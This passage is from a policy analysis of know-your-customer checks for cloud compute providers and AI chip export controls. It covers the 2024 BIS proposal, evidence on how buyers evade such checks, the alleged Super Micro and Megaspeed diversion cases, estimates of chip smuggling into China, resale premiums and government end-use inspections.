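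Providers could have chosen their own methods, as long as these gave them good reason to believe that customers were who they claimed to be. They would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and tell BIS each year how often checks had failed. A foreign customer who convincingly claimed to be American would have avoided verification, and BIS asked for comments on whether providers could tell such customers from actual Americans.

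The proposal also covered foreign resellers, which buy access to an American cloud and sell it to customers the cloud company may never deal with. American providers could have worked only with resellers that ran equivalent checks, and would have had 30 days to end the relationship after receiving evidence that a reseller was not running them. The proposal did not count a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company as an American provider, so unless the subsidiary was itself a reseller, a customer could apparently have avoided the checks by moving its account there.

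The proposal would have required providers to report any foreign customer they knew, or thought very likely, to be training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and disclosed the training run. BIS planned to define such models separately. The 2023 executive order behind this part of the proposal had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

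Providers could avoid the identity checks by running a programme against abuse. They would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watch for them and respond, for example by suspending the account. When deciding on an exemption, BIS would also consider whether the provider shared data on abuse with other companies and voluntarily helped the police. This route would probably have suited companies with very many small customers, because providers would judge customers mainly by what they did. The exemption did not cover the reporting of training runs.

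The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the proposal would cost between $277,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher number includes every American telecommunications reseller, and most of these probably don't sell cloud services. Checking a new account would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. Even the high estimate is based on only 1,000 new accounts per company each year, which seems low for a company the size of Amazon Web Services.

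The estimates include no loss of customers. BIS also assumed that foreign resellers would comply, so it did not consider how many might start selling access to another country's cloud instead.

The proposal seems never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, listed it as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign of a final rule since. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the provisions on resellers and training runs. He left in place his own order from January 2021, which underlies the basic identity checks.

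American cloud companies still have no general duty to verify their foreign customers' identities. The 2024 proposal would have covered rentals inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would at least have had to identify itself. The November 2026 rule leaves out these rentals.

### A check for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a narrower scheme that would reserve thorough checks for customers who use about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Egan and Heim did not fix a number because they wanted the government to adjust the threshold as training became more efficient.

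Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by outside estimates. The Japanese operator's Chinese tenant, running 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would need about 19 months to do the same. It would need eight years to reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it exceeds the November rule's capacity threshold on its first day.

Under the scheme, a large customer would have to identify its directors and owners, describe its project and disclose any subtenants. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those on the Entity List or with unexplained funding. It would set alerts at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

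Egan and Heim borrowed much of this from banking, where customers' reactions to reporting rules are partly known. US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but few did so until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive, with some splitting their money between several accounts or days to stay below the limit. Moving to another American bank would not have helped them, because every one had the same duty. Egan and Heim, like Avellar and Grunewald, want compute providers to share information so that they can catch customers who split their projects in the same way, although competition law may restrict this.

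They also opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds because it might reduce US market share while China developed its own compute or found it elsewhere. They accepted that even identity checks could drive customers who value privacy to countries with looser rules if the United States alone required them.

Part of Egan and Heim's answer was to keep the burden small. In 2023 the threshold would have affected only a handful of models, whose developers could easily afford the paperwork. They also wanted the United States to persuade other countries to adopt the same checks, starting with those that host many data centres. In the long run they envisaged an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. They preferred persuasion, though Washington could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused.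 In November 2026 Washington used access to chips as leverage before any common scheme existed.

This is a reasonable plan for limiting losses, but it contains no estimate of how many customers would leave without it.

### What the industry predicted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for views on identity checks in 2021 and received 21 comments. According to its summary, some commenters predicted that foreign customers would move to cloud companies based in other countries. They were worried about a separate power in the plan, which would let the Commerce Secretary ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign users or a whole country, rather than about identity checks. A customer that might lose its account because of other people in its country has a much better reason to leave than one that only has to show a document.

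The summary includes no figures, examples or named customers to support the prediction. The original comments may contain some, but BIS did not use them in its cost estimates. Most commenters were concerned about the cost of complying with the identity checks. Some thought the checks would fail because skilled hackers would get round them.

When the full proposal came out, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, supported the exemption for companies with programmes against abuse. It argued that good security practice would do more than identity checks. It also wanted BIS to split the proposal in two and consult industry properly, so that the rules would not undermine American competitiveness. The concern is plausible, though companies that would pay for the checks also have an interest in raising it.

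Cloud companies already carry out some checks voluntarily. The 2021 commenters said providers had no standard set of information to collect, but normally require an email address and a method of payment. BIS believed that many already collected everything on its list. Large customers face more questions. An order big enough to reach Egan and Heim's threshold costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves negotiations with sales staff, who may check the customer's identity to make sure it can pay. Microsoft has called for mandatory checks of this kind.

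No published study seems to have measured how identity checks affect customers' choice of cloud provider. The 2024 proposal never took effect, so its impact could not be measured. Voluntary checks are hard to study because companies introduce their own at different times and have little reason to publish how many customers give up partway through. The nearest evidence comes from two other things people buy online, web addresses and companies.

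### Spammers and Chinese web addresses

Spam messages usually link to a website, so spammers need a steady supply of domains. In 2009 many of them used domains ending in .cn, China's country code. That December, the Chinese organisation in charge of .cn began to require a paper application with copies of a business licence and the applicant's identity document.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, studied what spammers did next. They combined historical registration records with collections of spam from the same period to see how many domains spammers registered under each ending and which ones they then used in messages.

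Spammers largely stopped registering .cn domains and turned to other endings, especially Russia's .ru. The identity requirement rid China of customers it did not want but did much less for people who received spam, because a .ru link leads to a fake pharmacy just as well as a .cn link does. The displacement rate would therefore have been about as high measured in capability as in units.

The study compares spammers' behaviour before and after the rule changed, so other events at the time could have contributed to the move. But the move was sudden and specific to .cn, which makes the new requirement the most likely cause. The study provides less evidence about honest customers. Private individuals without a business licence could no longer register a .cn domain, and some presumably chose another ending too.

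### Asking for a company without showing identification

Customers can also hide behind shell companies, which have no real business of their own. Under FATF's international standards, firms that set up companies should identify their customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tested whether these firms do so in *Global Shell Games*.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, randomly varying the message. Some emails came from apparently harmless customers, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

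Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of their replies, including 22 per cent in which they did not ask for any. If there is a 22 per cent chance that a firm asks for no identification in any given reply, the chance of getting at least one such reply out of *n* is 1 − 0.78ⁿ. This is about 71 per cent after five replies and 92 per cent after ten, so a customer who wants to stay anonymous has to do little more than send extra emails.

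Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to ask for identification, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. The firms were somewhat more careful about terrorism, since fewer replied to emails that raised it. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, possibly because tax havens had been under more pressure to enforce them.

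These results are a problem for Egan and Heim's long-term plan, because they want to imitate FATF. The company sellers already had common terms on paper, and almost half of those that replied ignored them. An international agreement on cloud checks would need inspections or penalties in each country to prevent the same outcome.

The experiment tested sellers, so it shows that less demanding suppliers were easy to find but not how many real customers looked for them. The researchers also did not complete the purchases, and some firms might have asked for documents later.

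### From web addresses to clusters of chips

How well this evidence applies to compute depends on how much of it the customer needs.

| | Hacker who needs a few servers | Organisation that needs thousands of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers | Many, in many countries | Few, often with no spare capacity |
| How it orders | Online, within minutes | By negotiation, often well in advance |
| What the provider knows without new rules | An email address and a payment method | Usually the customer's name, finances and approximate needs |
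| Cost of moving | Very low | High, with a risk of long delays |
| Effect of splitting the order | Little | Slower training |

Rented servers, like web addresses, are cheap and sold by many companies, and hackers expect to abandon them soon. BIS cited hackers' habit of abandoning servers as one reason for its proposal. If only American cloud providers checked identities, most hackers would probably go to a foreign provider or use a false name, so displacement could be nearly as high as it was for spam. The checks could still make attacks less convenient and give investigators a few more leads.

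An organisation that wants to train a large model has fewer choices. Egan and Heim point out that chips are so scarce that customers who want thousands of them have to request them in advance. Developers also prefer one large, closely connected cluster to small groups of chips in different data centres. Most customers need either far less compute than the threshold or far more, so a company that needs a lot would struggle to pass as a small customer.

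A seller learns less from an identity check on a customer that orders thousands of chips than from one on a smaller customer. Oracle knew that Tencent was its tenant before it cancelled the lease. A $39 check would also hardly influence such a large customer's choice of supplier.

A large customer's response to an identity check depends on what it expects to happen after it gives its name. A Canadian laboratory that expects to get its chips has little reason to switch providers over the check. A Chinese company that expects a refusal has a strong reason to find another provider or hide who it is. It may find switching harder than spammers did when they moved to .ru, because there may be no comparable cluster to move to.

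The shell-company experiment is much more relevant to hiding a buyer's identity. A company that wants a large cluster needs only one lenient seller of shell companies to order from a strict cloud provider under a new name, and the shell costs almost nothing compared with the chips. But a new company with no products and unclear owners will attract more attention if it orders 15,000 chips than if it rents one server, and the provider has more money at stake if the customer turns out to be a fraud.

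Some honest customers might still leave. A European laboratory might not mind showing its registration documents but object to an American cloud company telling the US government when the laboratory trains a large model. It might consider the size and timing of its training runs a trade secret, or distrust what the government would do with the information. These concerns would matter far more to the laboratory than 20 minutes of staff time, and a European provider with enough chips could win its business by promising not to report.

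## Buyers who accept conditions and break them

In a supplier's sales figures, a buyer who signs the terms and then breaks them looks the same as one who complies.

Better checks can seem to fail because they send more buyers to a rival, even when they reduce the computing power available for forbidden uses. Suppose 100 buyers each want one chip for a forbidden use. With weak checks, 50 deceive the supplier and the other 50 buy from a rival whose chips perform 60 per cent as well. The supplier then improves its checks enough to stop all deception, and the rival can serve only 80 of the buyers. The rival's sales to this group rise from 50 chips to 80, but the group's computing power falls from the equivalent of 80 of the supplier's chips to 48.

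| | Weak checks | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who deceive the supplier | 50 | 0 |
| Buyers who go to the rival | 50 | 80 |
| Buyers who go without | 0 | 20 |
| Sales the supplier loses | 50 | 100 |
| Performance available for the forbidden use | 50 + 30 = 80 | 48 |

With the stricter checks, the performance available for the forbidden use falls by two-fifths. The supplier's losses also double and the rival sells 60 per cent more, so a critic could say the checks drove customers away.

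In the AI chip trade, the company that signs the end-use terms is often a middleman, paid for the chips by a company that wants to use them in a way the terms forbid. Two cases from Southeast Asia account for most of the publicly alleged diversion of chips to China.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors charged him and two others, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to break US export controls. They allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy Nvidia-based servers as if for its own use, and that many of the servers then went to China. According to the allegations reported in iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, the Southeast Asian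 company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth of these went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that buyers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a December 2024 report in The Information cited by Fortune (2025). Super Micro's compliance team inspected the Southeast Asian company's sites, where prosecutors say the team was shown thousands of the non-working replicas.

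The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company. In the sales figures, the company appeared as a large customer that had accepted the terms. A supplier that exposes such a customer loses the revenue, so it has less incentive to look closely. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

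Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. His trial has reportedly moved to March 2027. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's part in it or how many of the servers reached China.

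### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, joined Nvidia's partner programme that November after telling Nvidia that Alibaba would be a main customer. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Megaspeed legally rented computing capacity in Malaysia to Alibaba, but some of the servers later went to a company in Shanghai in breach of US controls. If so, Megaspeed had a genuine business that would have satisfied many checks.

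Officials and Nvidia examined Megaspeed several times:

| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A US official visited a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia | Some chips were still in boxes, but there was no firm evidence of diversion |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month |
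| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive | The Justice Department took over a criminal investigation |
| 2026 | Indonesian police raided a subsidiary | They found rows of empty server racks |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List | They lose most of their access to US exports |

UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Chinese-language summary of a New York Times report, describes the first visit, and NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* describes the raid. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments covers the 2025 events, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises that statement.

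The most informative check was Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The missing 50,000 might have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, so the gap alone does not prove that any went to China.

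Ownership checks gave less warning. UDN reports that Nvidia had confirmed Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026) traced the ownership further and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. NDTV, relaying the Financial Times, says Nvidia's server partners also had to show that large customers had three years of corporate records. Megaspeed's founders had bought an existing company and renamed it, so a new business could have an older company's records.

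The effect of the "no sell" list is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times claim that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department allowed it to ship to Megaspeed. It also says it refuses to approve a server maker's sale if the maker names Megaspeed as the customer.

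The Entity List decision came 17 months after the June 2025 inspection. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Republican senator complained about the delay after news of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to the company. A penalty this late deters less because the buyer can keep trading in the meantime and may doubt that it will ever come.

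None of this is a finding of guilt. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule adding Megaspeed to the list cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Prosecutors had announced no charges against the company by early December, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* notes that such investigations can end without charges. Megaspeed says it conducts lawful business and follows US export controls.

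### How much compute was smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved compute equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers chips that entered China in 2024 and 2025 and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

One of the two kinds of evidence Epoch AI uses is reports and indictments about chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so most of the total comes from two cases that no court has fully resolved.

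Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may not have arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of the calculation uses the midpoints of those ranges:

- Super Micro 106,000 + Megaspeed 55,000 + other cases 30,000 = 191,000
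- after a further discount of a fifth for inaccurate reporting: about 153,000
- if outsiders have detected 80 per cent of smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 190,000
- if they have detected 25 per cent: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000
- if they have detected 10 per cent: 153,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 1.5 million

Epoch AI's simulation of the diversion evidence gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, and its central guess for that rate is 25 per cent. Epoch AI based this guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect.

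The second kind of evidence comes from resale. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to journalists. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but their intervals are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and some of the same cases appear in both.

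Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS (2025) calls this an extrapolation from known cases). Epoch AI converts it and ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 into H100-equivalents:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
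|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of older chips. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

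Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese importers have little reason to hide these servers, because receiving them is legal in China if the importer pays the tariffs, according to the Financial Times story *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the alleged Super Micro sales. That is compatible with Epoch AI's total, because Malaysia is only one route, but customs figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

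Individual diverted shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50, worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, forecast that about 60 per cent of the AI compute China added in 2026 would come from legally imported H200s and 25 per cent from Huawei. The remaining 15 per cent would come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally through proxies. He put the total at the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000.

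The forecast implied that smuggling would fall sharply. Fifteen per cent of the total is 48,000 B300s, or about 163,000 H100s at the ratio of 3.4 H100s per B300 implied by the November rule's performance measure. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is almost three times as high. A fall was plausible because Washington had just agreed to allow sales of the H200, and a Chinese company that can buy a good chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler.

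H200 sales to China, the largest part of Grunewald's forecast, have fallen short. Nvidia had earned nothing from them by April, the newsletter AI Central reports, and most of the chips meant for China were still in Hong Kong in November. If no H200s had arrived and the rest of the forecast had been correct, the share from smuggling and proxies would have risen from 15 to 37.5 per cent with no increase in the number of chips from those sources. Some H200s arrived, so the effect is smaller. The shortage could also have increased smuggling, although the prosecutions of 2026 may have disrupted some of the main suppliers.

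### What buyers pay for smuggled chips

Few buyers would pay a smuggler more than the maker's price if they could simply order the chips. The premium they pay therefore roughly measures what conditions and checks cost the buyers who evade them.

Epoch AI gives both prices for two large orders, from which the prices per chip follow:

| Order | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Premium |
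|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
| 4,800 chips | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |

The resale prices are close to each other and to the price of a third order, described in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), in which servers with 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The maker's prices differ much more, perhaps because they include different amounts of server equipment, so the resale premiums are uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In its account of the Megaspeed investigation, NDTV mentions buyers paying several times the retail price but gives no figures for particular orders.

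A premium has three parts: the middlemen's costs, compensation for the risk of punishment, and any extra profit from scarcity. Only the first two measure what verification costs an evader. Suppose a chip costs $25,000 from the maker and $50,000 from a smuggler. If transport and paperwork cost $5,000 and the smuggler wants $10,000 for the risk, the remaining $10,000 of the premium is profit from scarcity. Better checks would raise the first two parts, but a new Chinese import restriction could raise the third without any change in American checks. The tripling of H200 server prices in China by October 2026 is therefore poor evidence that verification had improved.

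The premium is also evidence of how strong demand is. In the earlier model, a chip cost 60 and was worth 100 to a buyer with a forbidden use, who could gain 10 by using a rival's chip instead. That buyer would pay a smuggler at most 90, a premium of 50 per cent, or 100 if the rival had sold out. A buyer who pays double the maker's price must value the chip far more or have much worse alternatives.

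Despite these prices, Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in three months of 2025, when Washington was also blocking sales of the weaker H20, according to the Financial Times story. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", quoted in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

Legal renting in third countries probably kept premiums down until November 2026. If the November rule closes that option and Huawei remains sold out, smugglers will be able to charge higher prices, so more people will find the risk worth taking. Higher resale prices during 2027 would suggest that the rule had made compute scarcer for Chinese companies, while an increase in smuggled chips would mean that some tenants had switched from renting legally to using deception.

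### Government end-use checks

The US government catches deceptive buyers abroad mainly through end-use checks, which are inspections in person. BIS has made roughly a thousand a year in recent years, across all the items it controls, and most have had favourable results. The failure rate is a poor guide to how many buyers cheat, because it is inflated by officials choosing suspicious customers to inspect, while buyers who deceive the inspectors still pass and so lower it.

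A larger problem is that BIS needs the host government's permission to inspect. China refused visits to high-performance computers before June 1998 and held up checks again during the pandemic. A Chinese company might have been willing to admit inspectors but unable to.

Under a policy BIS adopted on 7 October 2022, if a government prevented an end-use check for 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Unverified List and, after another 60 days without a check, to the stricter Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List the same day.

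China allowed inspections, and in December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them. It removed 27 more in August 2023. Russia did not cooperate under the same policy, so BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

The comparison suggests that the threat worked because China could lose access to American goods. Its companies still bought many of them, whereas sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russian companies off from most. The easing of pandemic restrictions could explain some of China's cooperation, but the first removals came within ten weeks of the new policy, when China was only beginning to relax them. This is fairly good evidence that a condition can change behaviour when the other side would lose access it values by refusing.

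The Chinese government became more willing to allow visits, but that does not mean buyers became more honest. An official can visit a company that has declared its purchase, but a Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips never dealt with the American seller and does not appear in its records. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, after China had started to cooperate.

The useful checks on smuggled AI chips are those in the countries the chips pass through. Singapore helped the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, so BIS had permission to check there. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Those cases may deter middlemen more than another favourable inspection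 would. A middleman who expects prison will want a higher premium, and some customers will buy Huawei's slower chips instead.
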